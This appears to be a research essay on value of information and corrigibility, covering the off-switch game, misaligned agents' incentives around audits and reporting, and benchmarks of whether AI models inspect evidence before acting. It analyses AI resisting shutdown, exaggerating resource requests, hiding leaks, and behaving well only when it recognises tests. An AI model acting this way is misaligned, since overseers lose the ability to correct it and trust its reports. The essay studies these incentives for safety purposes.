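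Without the bottom row, the AI's uncertainty gives it a good reason to allow the shutdown, even though it thinks people are less competent than it is. With that row, it should resist the shutdown unless the loss from finding out would exceed 30. It still regards people as a source of information, but it can ask or watch them without giving up control.

Once the AI has learned all it can from its designers, it has no further use for their answers. If it is still uncertain, it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, just as Rao decides whether to treat based on her credence after the last useful test. The AI may also resist being switched off before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will be able to do more good later if it stays on.

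This is true whether or not the AI has learned people's values correctly. If it has, ignoring a veto may not harm them. Astral Codex Ten calls such a system a *sovereign*, an AI so good that nobody would want to stop it. If the AI has settled on the wrong values, people need the off switch, but the AI has just as much reason to keep them from using it.

Designers might try to keep the AI deferential by making it believe it can't find out what people want. Arbital replies that this undermines the original reason for deferring, which was that people, left to themselves, would do what the AI's true goal requires. If their behaviour depends on that goal, the AI can learn about it by observing them.

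### The assistance-game reply

Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, calls models like the off-switch game *assistance games*. He answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published.

He argued that resisting shutdown to keep observing is itself a plan, so the theorem applies to it. An AI that is unsure whether people would allow this plan should propose it and let them decide, unless the plan is guaranteed to be harmless.

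This is right if people would veto the plan only when it is worse by the standard the AI is using. The people in the table don't meet that condition. They switch the AI off and get 70 when they could have had nearly 100, which is a mistake from the AI's point of view, so the theorem gives it no reason to defer to them. Rational and well-informed people would leave the AI on if it could deliver what they want, and would switch it off only if its idea of what they want differed from their own. The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, because it concerns a case where the AI expects people to veto something that is better by its own standard.

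Russell denied that a well-designed AI would end up in that position. In his view, it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true goal zero probability, as would a prior that allows only making paperclips in one of three colours. Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to become certain, because it will stop investigating once further evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it. He expects that, under any learning rule people now know how to state, the AI will still be far from their true values when it stops.

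A broad prior is not enough to answer him. Alice's veto of the hotel above the nightclub fits both the hypothesis that she dislikes noise and the hypothesis that she chooses badly. If both hypotheses predict the same vetoes, the AI's relative confidence in them will stay where its prior set it, however many vetoes it sees. Other evidence, such as how she sleeps, might help the AI tell them apart, but only if its designers have given it the right ideas about what such evidence shows.

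Russell also suggested that a small error would do little damage. If the AI settled on a goal that was 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. But he was measuring the error by its results. A goal can rank almost every outcome as Alice would and still rank highest an outcome she hates. Rob's model of her, for example, is wrong only about noise, but the cheapest central hotel may be the noisiest.

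Russell and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Russell compared learning human values to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a correct method is progress even if nobody has calculated the answer yet. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method for learning values would be progress, but towards a sovereign, an AI that wouldn't let anyone shut it down or correct its method. One error in that method could therefore be permanent. Astral Codex Ten didn't pick a winner, but identified the crux as whether an AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want.

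Another entry, Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, says the AI would have to treat its whole method of working out what people want as possibly mistaken, and let them correct it for that reason. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't have this effect, because an agent that maximises expected utility averages over everything it is uncertain about, including any doubts it can put a number on, and then takes the action with the best average result. The AI would have to believe that its conclusions about its own goal will be wrong even after it allows for that belief. Arbital compares this to a man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that whichever city he picks will be the wrong one. Nobody has turned the comparison into a working design, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still describes corrigibility as an open problem.

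## What an agent with different goals still wants to know

The assistants in the off-switch game wanted whatever their designers wanted but were unsure what that was. Suppose instead that an agent has a settled goal of its own and ranks some outcomes differently from its designers. It may simply ignore something they care about, without being hostile to them, as an agent focused on clearing a fault might ignore a customer database.

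An agent whose goals differ from its designers' still has reason to know whether its plan will work. If a flaw would make the plan fail by the agent's own standard, the earlier table for auditing a plan applies unchanged, and the free audit is worth 6.3 to the agent. If the designers can stop or punish it, the agent also has reason to find out what they would think of the plan, because it has to predict what they will do. It has less reason to find out whether the plan would harm them, since that matters to the agent only if the harm, or the designers' response to it, would affect something the agent cares about.

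### The audit when only the designers lose

Suppose one plan in ten has a flaw that leaks customers' private records. When a leak happens, the designers lose everything the plan was worth to them, but the agent loses nothing. The agent loses 10 whenever it revises a plan, flawed or not.

| | Plan is flawed | Plan is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the plan | Designers 80, agent 90 | Designers 90, agent 90 |
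| Carry it out unchanged | Designers 0, agent 100 | Designers 100, agent 100 |

The designers' payoffs and the audit are the same as before. The audit flags 18% of plans, and revising a flagged plan gains the designers 35 on average, so the audit is still worth 6.3 to them. The agent gets 100 from carrying out the plan and 90 from revising it, whatever the audit finds, so the audit is worth nothing to the agent.

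If the designers see the result and impose a revision on every plan the audit flags, the agent loses 10 on 18% of its plans, so the audit is worth −1.8 to it. The value-of-information theorem doesn't apply because the agent can no longer carry out a flagged plan unchanged.

Now suppose the designers will run the audit anyway and cancel any unrevised plan it flags, leaving the agent with 0. If the agent can't tell which plans they will cancel, it should revise all of them and get 90, since going ahead unrevised would average only 82. If it can first run an audit that gives the same results, it can revise just the plans they would cancel and average 98.2. The audit is now worth 8.2 to the agent, more than it is worth to the designers, although the agent still doesn't care about leaks.

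An agent might also care about the designers to some extent. Let it give their utilities a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1 − *w*, assuming that the two scales are comparable. After a positive result, revising the plan gains the designers 35 and costs the agent 10, so the agent values the revision at

35*w* − 10(1 − *w*) = 45*w* − 10

The audit is therefore worth max(0, 0.18(45*w* − 10)) to the agent. This value is zero until *w* reaches about 0.22, then rises to 2.25 when *w* is 0.5 and 6.3 when *w* is 1. An agent with a *w* of 0.2 cares about leaks and would revise a plan it knew was flawed, but a positive result leaves it only 50% confident of a flaw, which isn't enough to make it revise. If the audit were perfect, a *w* of just over 0.11 would be enough, so designers can partly make up for an agent's weak concern with a more accurate test.

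An agent with a *w* of 0.3 uses this audit exactly as the designers would like, although it gives its own interests more than twice the weight of theirs. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, show that such agreement doesn't extend far. They ask when a person should be willing to leave *every* decision in some range to an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values. If the range is rich enough, she should do so only if learning what the agent believes and wants would lead her to adopt its preferences between acts. For a narrower range, she can tolerate much larger differences. In the audit, for instance, the agent with a *w* of 0.3 would stop revising flagged plans if it lost more than 15 by revising, instead of 10. Designers who had watched it handle small losses perfectly would have little evidence about how it would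 handle larger ones.

### Tracing a path to the agent's utility

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to test, without numbers, whether a fact could be useful to an agent. The test uses a diagram with a node for each variable, including the agent's decision and its utility, and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. A variable has value of information if adding such an arrow would raise the highest expected utility the agent could achieve.

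The test asks whether the variable is still connected to a utility that the decision can affect, once we take as given the decision and everything else the agent observes. A connection can run along arrows in either direction, but some paths are blocked:

- If one variable affects a second, which affects a third, observing the second blocks the path.
- If two variables have a common cause, observing the cause blocks the path between them.
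- If two variables have a common effect, the path between them through that effect is blocked unless the agent observes the effect or something further downstream of it.

If every path is blocked, the variable is worthless to the agent whatever the numbers are. If some path is open, the variable would be valuable for at least some numbers.

In one example, a university uses a program to predict new students' grades, and the program is given each student's gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects the grade through the quality of the education. Gender has no effect on the grade, so it is useless to the program. Race is useless too, because it affects the grade only through the school, which the program already has. If the university hides the school from the program, race becomes useful.

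In the audit, the flaw affects only the designers' losses, and the agent's utility depends only on whether it revises. No path connects the flaw to the agent's utility, so even a perfectly accurate audit would be worthless to this agent. Giving the agent some concern for the designers adds an arrow from their losses to its utility. A threat to cancel flawed plans adds another path, through the cancellation. But an open path shows only that the audit *could* have value. An agent with a *w* of 0.1 has an open path, and the audit is still worthless to it. Everitt and colleagues consider only a single decision, and they acknowledge that their method requires knowing what causes what and can't compare the strengths of incentives.

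The diagram also helps show what an agent wants to know about its designers' opinions. If those opinions affect the agent only through a verdict on its plan, and it already knows the verdict, it has no use for the designers' reasons, just as the program has no use for race. The assistant in the off-switch game would still want to hear the reasons, because they are evidence about its own goal.

### What it would report

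Even when such an agent learns something useful to its designers, it may not tell them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this problem. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts on the sender's report. The paper shows that the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. It also shows that, under further assumptions, the reports can be more informative when the sender and receiver want more similar things.

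Suppose a job needs between 0 and 100 hours of computing time, with every figure equally likely, and only the agent knows how many. The designers want to grant exactly what the job needs, while the agent wants 10 hours more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and what that side wants. If the designers believed the exact figures the agent reported, the agent would add 10 to each. The designers would then subtract 10, which would give the agent a reason to add 20, and so on.

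The agent can still credibly report whether the job needs more or less than 30 hours. The designers then grant the middle of the reported range, which is 15 hours for "less" and 65 for "more". If the job needs exactly 30 hours, the agent wants 40, which is equally far from both grants. The agent prefers the 15-hour grant for a shorter job and the 65-hour grant for a longer one, so it has no reason to lie. An agent that wants only 5 extra hours can credibly distinguish three ranges, divided at about 13 and 47 hours. One that wants 25 or more extra hours can't credibly report anything.

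The agent loses from this too. With two ranges, the average squared difference between the hours it gets and the hours it wants is about 408. If it could bind itself to report exact figures, and the designers knew this, it would always get 10 hours fewer than it wanted, and the average would be 100. It therefore has reason to want its designers to trust it completely, but once they do, it has reason to exaggerate by 10 hours.

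The sender in this model already has the information, but in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei 2015) she must pay to acquire it, and the receiver can't see what she investigates. As long as she doesn't choose her investigation at random, she reports everything she has learned, however much her interests differ from the receiver's. If she were going to give the same report after two different findings, she could have saved money by not distinguishing them. The conflict of interest therefore affects what she investigates but not how fully she reports her findings. An agent might truthfully report all it knows about a plan and still have avoided questions whose answers it wouldn't have wanted to pass on.

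Pei's result assumes that the sender has no other use for the information and can always save effort by investigating less closely. These assumptions often don't hold for software agents. An agent may discover the leak while checking whether its plan will work, and then it has something to withhold. The result also fails if the receiver can see what the sender investigated. The sender may then investigate something because the receiver would act differently if she didn't, even though she won't report everything she finds. Monitoring an agent's research could therefore make it investigate more without making it report more.

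An agent has fewer options if it can't fake the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Sobel and Crawford's with an older approach in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. An audit log that the agent can't forge fits the older approach. The agent will show the designers a pass if that helps its plan, so they should be suspicious if it shows them nothing. Suppose they know that it would show them any pass, but not whether it has run the audit. If they think there is more than about a 14% chance that it has, its silence should raise their credence in a flaw above one ninth, the threshold above which they would rather revise the plan.

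An agent with different goals will sometimes want its designers to see more evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove roughly that when two people disagree about how likely something is, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to her own view. Suppose the designers think there is a 10% chance that a plan is flawed, while the agent puts it at 1%. The agent expects an audit to lower the designers' estimate to about 6.5% on average. If the agent instead thinks the chance is 50%, it expects the audit to raise their estimate to about 26% on average. An agent that wants approval will therefore offer audits of the plans it thinks are sound, so its willingness to be audited is evidence about the plan.

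Designers can't check the answers to some questions even afterwards, such as what the agent believes about hidden damage to a system. Suppose they train the agent by rewarding the answers they judge to be best. It could learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the designers will find most convincing. Both policies earn the same reward where the designers can recognise the truth, but the second earns more where the truth sounds wrong to them. Consistency checks make a false story harder to maintain, but a capable agent may still manage it. One reason for hope is that an agent that reports its beliefs doesn't have to do the extra work of figuring out what to say. Whether training favours the policy that takes less work is an open question, and the rewards alone don't determine the answer.

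### Deciding what to show it

Designers can also limit what an agent knows. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who knows how many patients in a population need a risky treatment and asks an AI which ones they are. She chooses which of the patients' attributes the AI may use. The AI might share her goals, or it might want her to do as badly as possible.

In their example, 40% of patients need the treatment. Treating one of them is worth 1, treating anyone else is worth −1, and without help the designer would treat nobody. She lets the AI use an attribute that splits the patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this truthfully, for an average payoff of 0.4. In the worst case, the AI falsely reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and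 none of the smaller group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate the designer knows. She treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, for an average payoff of −0.6.

The designer can reduce the risk by limiting the AI to attributes that pick out small groups. Suppose that only 25% of patients need treatment, and the attribute picks out 1% of the population. The AI can't plausibly claim that most of the other 99% need treatment, so at worst it causes her to mistreat 1% of patients, and at best it identifies only 1% who need treatment. If no more than a third of patients need treatment, enlarging the group raises the number she could treat correctly at best and the number she could mistreat at worst by the same amount. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that a cautious designer should let the AI use attributes that pick out rare groups with a high need for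 treatment, but should not let it distinguish among the remaining patients.

In Fudenberg and Liang's worst case, the AI wants the exact opposite of what the designer wants, and the attributes are related to the disease in the most damaging way. The agent in the audit is partly aligned. It wouldn't invent leaks in sound plans, because it would lose 10 by revising them, and it would report real leaks if it lost nothing by revising. Fudenberg and Liang leave this kind of partial alignment as an open question.

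### Whether it would know that its goals differ

An agent can act on its own goal without knowing that its designers have a different one. Knowing about the difference affects what it tells them more than what it investigates. If it wrongly thought that they cared as little about leaks as it does, it would still find the audit worthless. But it would have no reason to hide that it had skipped the audit, so the designers could correct the agent.

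*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* calls an AI unknowingly misaligned if its human overseers are more confident than it is that it will someday behave very badly. The AI might fail to predict how it would act in situations it hasn't faced, such as a clear opportunity to take power, or after long reflection on its values. Someone could also have trained it to switch loyalties when it sees a password it doesn't know about. According to the essay, an AI is much less likely to misunderstand what its developers want.

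The essay estimates the chance that a misaligned AI would be in this position by multiplying three guesses:

- 25% that it can't learn its values through introspection
- 30% that it can't infer them from its past behaviour or from imagined situations
- 60% that humans can discover them by experiment and it can't

The product is 4.5%. Poor introspection and poor reflection are probably correlated, so the true figure could be higher unless the 30% already allows for this. The third guess excludes cases in which neither the AI nor its overseers know, which also matter for whether the AI would hide anything.

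*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* gives a reason to expect that a capable agent would find out what its goals are. An agent working on a long task has to keep asking what each step is for. It may eventually ask why it is carrying out the user's request, and its training gives only an implicit answer. Understanding its goals would help it achieve them, so it has an instrumental reason to pursue the question. It might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or it might reach a conclusion its developers never intended. The essay reports no experiments that had directly studied this as of September 2025, and it presents its argument as tentative.

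Both essays consider it more likely than not that a capable agent with a different goal would learn of the difference, but neither has much evidence. Even partial knowledge may affect what the agent does. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* compares an AI that thinks it *might* turn out to have a long-term goal to someone who freezes her eggs because she might want children later. The AI could try to gain influence now in case it does turn out to have such a goal. Uncertainty can also help the designers. An agent that is unsure whether leaks matter to it should run the audit and revise flagged plans if it thinks there is more than a 22% chance that it shares the designers' utilities.

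If designers discover the difference before the agent does, they must decide whether to tell it. The same essay suggests that an agent that was told might pursue its goal more consistently, or lose its incentive to do useful work while pretending to be aligned. But if both sides knew what the agent wanted, they might be able to make a deal.

### Penalties, proof and tests

A fine for leaks can give the agent a reason to look for them. Suppose each leak costs the agent an average fine of *x*, after allowing for the chance that nobody discovers it. Going ahead with a flagged plan then costs the agent *x*/2 on average, while revising it costs 10. If *x* is below 20, the agent goes ahead even with flagged plans, so the audit is still worthless to it. If *x* is 90, the audit is worth 6.3 to the agent, the same as to the designers. If *x* is above 820, the agent revises every plan regardless, so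 the audit is worthless. Designers who discover only one leak in ten need a fine of 900 to bring the average to 90.

Fining the agent only if it *knew* about the flaw would give it a reason not to look, even though this rule might seem fairer. The agent could skip the audit and carry out every plan unchanged without risking a fine, whereas running the audit would mean having to revise the flagged plans, at an average cost of 1.8.

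A fine also gives the agent a reason to hide leaks. Suppose it can pay 4 to cover up any leak from a plan, and the average fine is 90. Without the audit, it would pay for a cover-up on every plan. With the audit, it would pay only on flagged plans and accept the small risk of a fine on the others, which reduces its average cost from 4 to 1.62. The audit is then worth 2.38 to the agent and nothing to the designers. Everitt and colleagues also have a test for this kind of incentive, in which an agent may have reason to influence any variable on a path of arrows from its decision to its utility. A fine puts the designers' discovery of the leak on such a path. Having several agents report on each other's plans may help. Kartik and colleagues find that, under some conditions, when concealing or falsifying information is costly, each sender has more reason to reveal what it knows if the others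 reveal more.

Designers could instead require the agent to revise every plan unless it can show that the plan passed an audit. Running the audit is then worth 8.2 to the agent, because it avoids revising the 82% of plans that pass. This works even if the designers never discover a leak. But they need a log that includes every run and that the agent can't forge. Otherwise the agent could rerun failed audits and report only the passes. When no audit is available, the rule also forces a revision that the designers would slightly prefer to avoid.

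The risk of losing its designers' trust deters an agent in the same way a fine does. Suppose that trust is worth 1,000 to the agent, 2% of its tasks are secretly tests, and failing one loses the trust. Going ahead with a flagged plan saves it 10 but carries an expected loss of 20, so it revises the plan. If it can recognise nine in ten tests, however, only about 0.2% of the tasks that look real to it are tests. The expected loss from going ahead on one of those is only 2, less than the 10 it saves, so it behaves well mainly when it knows it is being tested. This reason to revise also disappears on the agent's last task, when it has no more use for trust.

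In *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen study tests of this kind. According to Fudenberg and Liang, the paper shows that a designer who runs enough tests can do as well as if she knew whether the AI was aligned, if the AI has imperfect recall and can't tell tests from real tasks. Some misaligned AIs eventually fail a test, and the others behave well to avoid failing one. The result depends on designers keeping the AI from learning which tasks are tests, and a misaligned agent would have good reason to find out.

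### Giving it a goal of honesty

Designers could also try to change what the agent wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that most goals give an agent reason to hide information that would lead people to change its goal, and proposes a way to remove that reason. The agent may refuse any change without penalty. Whether it refuses or accepts, its reward is what it predicts its original goal would achieve if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts, so it gains nothing by hiding the information. The method worked in two simple simulated worlds. But it doesn't make an agent care about leaks, so the agent could still have no use for the audit.

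A goal of honesty could make the agent report what it finds even when nobody is watching. If the agent counts each false report as a loss of 15, it will admit to a flaw when the resulting revision loses it 10, but not when the revision loses it 20. An absolute rule against lying would hold in both cases. But an agent can follow either policy without running the audit, because if it hasn't looked, it can honestly say that it doesn't know.

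The agent would have a reason to look only if it cared about the truth itself, or about whether its designers believe the truth. Running the audit and reporting the result improves the designers' expected Brier score by about 0.035. If they did nothing with the report, an agent that cared even slightly about their accuracy would have reason to run the audit. If they impose a revision after every positive, the agent loses 1.8 on average, so it must value a full point of Brier score at more than about 51 to have reason to run it. That is a strong commitment to accuracy for an agent that values a whole plan at only 100.

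Of these remedies, a strong commitment to accuracy depends least on the designers' ability to catch the agent. It would still apply on the last task and to leaks that nobody else could discover. But it is hard to train, because an agent that cared only about seeming honest would earn the same rewards.

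## Whether current AI agents check before they act

The agent whose flawed plans leaked private records had no reason to want an audit because it didn't care about leaks. People sometimes turn down a free check even when they seem to care about what they might learn.

### Moral wiggle room

In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, a participant called the dictator chose between two ways of paying herself and a stranger. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) lists the payments.

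| | Dictator gets | Stranger gets, version 1 | Stranger gets, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Some dictators knew they were in version 1, and 74% of them gave up a dollar by choosing B. Others knew only that the two versions were equally likely, and could click a button for free to find out which was real. 44% didn't click, and 86% of those chose A. Of the dictators who clicked and learned they were in version 1, only 25% chose A. So the share choosing B in version 1 fell from 74% to about 48%.

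If a dictator hasn't clicked, either option pays the stranger $3 on average, so she may as well take the extra dollar. It's puzzling that so many didn't click. Anyone who chooses B in version 1 must value a dollar for the stranger at 25 cents or more of her own money. If she values it at 50 cents, switching to B in version 1 is worth $1 to her, and clicking is worth half that, because there is a 50% chance that version 1 is the real one. Since 74% chose B when they knew the payments, at least about 74% should have clicked, but only 56% did.

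Dana and his colleagues called this opportunity *moral wiggle room*. As long as the dictator doesn't know which version is real, she can take the extra dollar without appearing selfish to herself or anyone else. Spiekermann mentions another explanation, that some people think they have less of an obligation to be fair when they are unsure of the consequences. Either way, clicking makes option A less attractive to them in version 1, so it isn't free information in the theorem's sense. A patient who declines a test for fear of bad news may be in a similar position.

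*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the effect in a double-blind experiment, which makes a wish to impress the experimenters a less likely explanation. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they simply received it. *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025) found that people were more likely to look if they had heard that others usually did.

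### The SAFE benchmark

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in four AI models, using a set of 900 scenarios called SAFE. In some of them, the model plays a clinical director about to launch an AI system for emergency triage. The model can inspect a validation report first or launch at once. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and halting earns 0. A model that inspects the report learns of an issue, then chooses whether to halt, launch anyway or launch with a partial fix.

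The prompt gives the share of such reports that contain an issue (10%, 40% or 70%) and how severe the issues usually are. A negligible issue is a documentation error that affects nobody, and a low one slightly degrades results in about 2% of edge cases. A medium one makes the system noticeably less accurate in about 15% of cases. A high one is a bias against a protected group. Inspecting deducts 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project. Tafveez also varied the professional field and how the prompt presented the evidence, and ran every scenario five times with each model.

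The table gives the share of runs in which each model inspected when the prompt offered the report directly.

| Model | Overall | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of an issue | 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
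| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

As the point penalty for inspecting rose, every model except Opus inspected much less. The mandatory review led GPT-5.5 and both Claude models to inspect almost every time, and o3 to inspect more often.

After finding a medium or high issue, the models usually halted, as they should. Both Claude models did so every time, GPT-5.5 in 94% of cases and o3 in 88%. Tafveez concludes that caution before inspecting and caution afterwards are separate traits, partly because Opus inspected most often but halted after only 53% of its inspections, compared with 74% for Sonnet. But Opus's figure is lower mostly because it inspected at similar rates at every severity, so about half of the issues it found were negligible or low and didn't call for a halt.

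### What the points would justify

Suppose an agent cares only about its points. Let *p* be the chance of an issue and *c* the price of inspecting. Assume that an undetected issue always makes the launch fail, and that the agent halts if it detects one. Then

- skipping is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p*
- inspecting is worth 100(1 − *p*) − *c*

so inspecting pays if 150*p* is greater than *c*. The most the agent should pay is 15 points when the chance of an issue is 10%, 60 points when it is 40%, and 105 points when it is 70%. Across the four prices, its inspection rate should therefore rise from 50% to 100% as the chance of an issue rises from 10% to 70%. Severity doesn't appear in the formula, so it should make no difference.

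The models did nearly the reverse. Raising the chance of an issue from 10% to 70% increased inspection rates by at most 21 points, while raising the severity from negligible to high increased o3's rate by 74 points.

The models may have calculated badly. However, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) found in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that even Qwen3-8B, a small model, could handle a comparable calculation. It had to find a prize in one of three boxes, and each box it checked before choosing shrank the prize by a stated fraction. When the prompt gave the chance that each box held the prize, the model followed the best strategy in 94% of cases, but this fell to 20% with its step-by-step thinking switched off. The SAFE prompt asks for the decision before the reasons, so a model that didn't think before answering might have relied on a rough impression.

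Another explanation is that the models weigh harm as well as points. A triage system biased against a protected group would hurt people, and the scoring doesn't count that harm. If a model treats it as equal to a further 450 points, inspecting is worth 600*p* points to it, where *p* is the chance of an issue. That is 60 points even when *p* is only 10%.

A third possibility is that the models cared only about points but rejected the assumption that every undetected issue makes the launch fail. A documentation error that affects nobody is unlikely to ruin a launch. If an issue has less than a 40% chance of causing failure, launching is still worth more than halting, even to an agent that knows about the issue. The report then can't change the agent's decision, so spending points on it is a waste. On this reading, severity is evidence about the chance of failure, and an agent trying to maximise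 points should respond to it.

Either of the last two explanations would also make probability look unimportant. Suppose that inspecting is worth nothing to a model at negligible or low severity, 150*p* at medium severity, and more than 600*p* at high severity. The stated probability then affects its choice only at medium severity. Averaged over all four levels, inspection would rise by about 13 points as the probability went from 10% to 70%. o3 and GPT-5.5 showed a similar rise, so the small average effect doesn't show that they miscalculated. Measuring the effect of probability at medium severity alone would be a better test.

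Some results still look like mistakes or habits. o3 inspected slightly less often when the chance of an issue was 70% than when it was 40%. Opus inspected in 85% of runs where the likely issue was negligible, so it often paid for information it didn't need.

### Avoiding a price or avoiding a duty

People may avoid information because it would oblige them to act. To test whether models do the same, Tafveez used 50 scenarios that separated the points lost by inspecting from the duties that inspecting would create. When inspecting lost no points and created no duty, all four models inspected every time. When it lost them 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3.

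A duty to fix problems had less effect. Tafveez made inspection free but told the models that they would have to fix any issue they found, which might delay or cancel the project. Opus and GPT-5.5 still inspected every time, and Sonnet did so in 90% of runs, but o3 did so in only 40%. When the prompt kept the duty but no longer mentioned delay or cancellation, o3's rate rose to 86%, so it seems to have been avoiding the possible loss of points more than the duty itself. Avoiding inspection for this reason can be sensible. If an issue has only a 20% chance of causing failure, launching is still worth 50 points, which the agent loses if it inspects and then has to cancel. The agent in the audit example had a similar reason to avoid a check when its designers would impose a revision on every plan the audit flagged.

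When inspecting meant losing 60 points, adding the duty raised Opus's inspection rate from 72% to 96% and GPT-5.5's from 33% to 55%. Tafveez suggests that mentioning obligations may make an inspection seem like part of the procedure. This could also explain why the mandatory review raised inspection rates.

These results count against the idea that the models prefer not to know, but the comparison with people is loose. A dictator gets the same payment whether or not she clicks, unless she then decides to be generous. In SAFE, the model loses 150 points if a launch fails, so inspecting helps its own score. A closer parallel would be a scenario in which only other people lose from a failure, like the audit that was worth 6.3 to the designers and nothing to the agent. *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, a study registered to run until the end of 2026, gives AI decision-makers a version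 of the dictator's choice.

### The reasons the models gave

Each model explained its decision in a few sentences, and another AI model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, sorted the explanations into categories. At least 92% of the explanations for inspecting and at least 99% of those for skipping weighed costs against benefits. None presented ignorance as an advantage. Gemini checked for that reason first when a model had skipped, so the order of the categories doesn't explain why it found no cases. But that reason was strictly defined, and a model could avoid information for a reason it doesn't write down.

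Tafveez then changed one feature at a time in selected scenarios where a model had skipped the inspection. Removing the price changed the decision in 91–100% of cases, and raising the severity changed it in 79–100%. Raising the chance of an issue to 70% changed only 9% of o3's decisions, 19% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Sonnet's, but 66% of Opus's. The higher probability appeared in more than 90% of Sonnet's new explanations. These explanations may still be honest, since a consideration can carry some weight without changing the decision.

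More worryingly, the explanations often left out what had changed the decision. When Tafveez replaced vague background records with a named report that might exist, 48–80% of the selected decisions changed, but only 20–68% of the new explanations mentioned this difference in the records. Tafveez chose these cases because the models had already responded to such wording. Across the whole benchmark, changing the wording usually did not change the decision.

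SAFE is a single preprint, and newer models have replaced all four that it tested. The model also learns from the prompt that evidence is available, what it costs and how likely it is to matter. An agent at work usually has to notice for itself that there is something to find out. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore (2026)*, researchers planted task solutions where agents would come across them. On one set of programming tasks, in more than 96% of the cases where an agent saw a solution and didn't use it, its reasoning never mentioned the solution. These agents apparently never recognised the evidence as relevant, rather than analysing it in a biased way.

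### Asking a person

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when they need to ask someone. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". An agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing fact if the question was about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

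The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the facts supplied and then with the option of asking for them. It also shows the share of missing facts each agent obtained by asking.

| Agent and type of task | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% |
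| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% |

Part of the drop comes from the design of the tasks, because an agent had to obtain every missing fact to solve one. An agent that finds each fact 61% of the time, independently, will find all four in only about one attempt in seven. But the low figures in the last column are still a failure, since asking an irrelevant question did not prevent an agent from solving the task. The agents usually made assumptions about the missing facts and continued.

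Agents can't always tell in advance what information they're missing. When Opus could read the task description but couldn't explore the database, it obtained 11% of the missing facts, compared with 61% when it could explore. An agent told to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss much of what it needs to know.

Agents also find it hard to recognise when they shouldn't act at all. *AgentAbstain (2026)* gave 17 models pairs of similar tasks, one they should carry out and one they shouldn't. On average, the models were right on 81% of the tasks they should carry out and 59% of those they shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did at least as well on the second kind as on the first.

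Each question an agent asks takes up someone's time, so asking more isn't always better. According to *CONTRA (2026)*, agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that asks whenever several draft programs behave differently produces many unnecessary ones. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead have the agent estimate how much an answer would improve its choice and subtract the burden on the user. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis.

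Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing facts. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other.

### Checking the work

Agents can also check too much. In one example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play (2026)*, an agent could pay to inspect 14 options before choosing one. It found the best option, worth about 93, within the first few inspections, but inspected all 14 anyway. The inspections cost 134 in total, so it lost about 41. After training, it stopped at eight inspections, which cost 27, and gained about 66.

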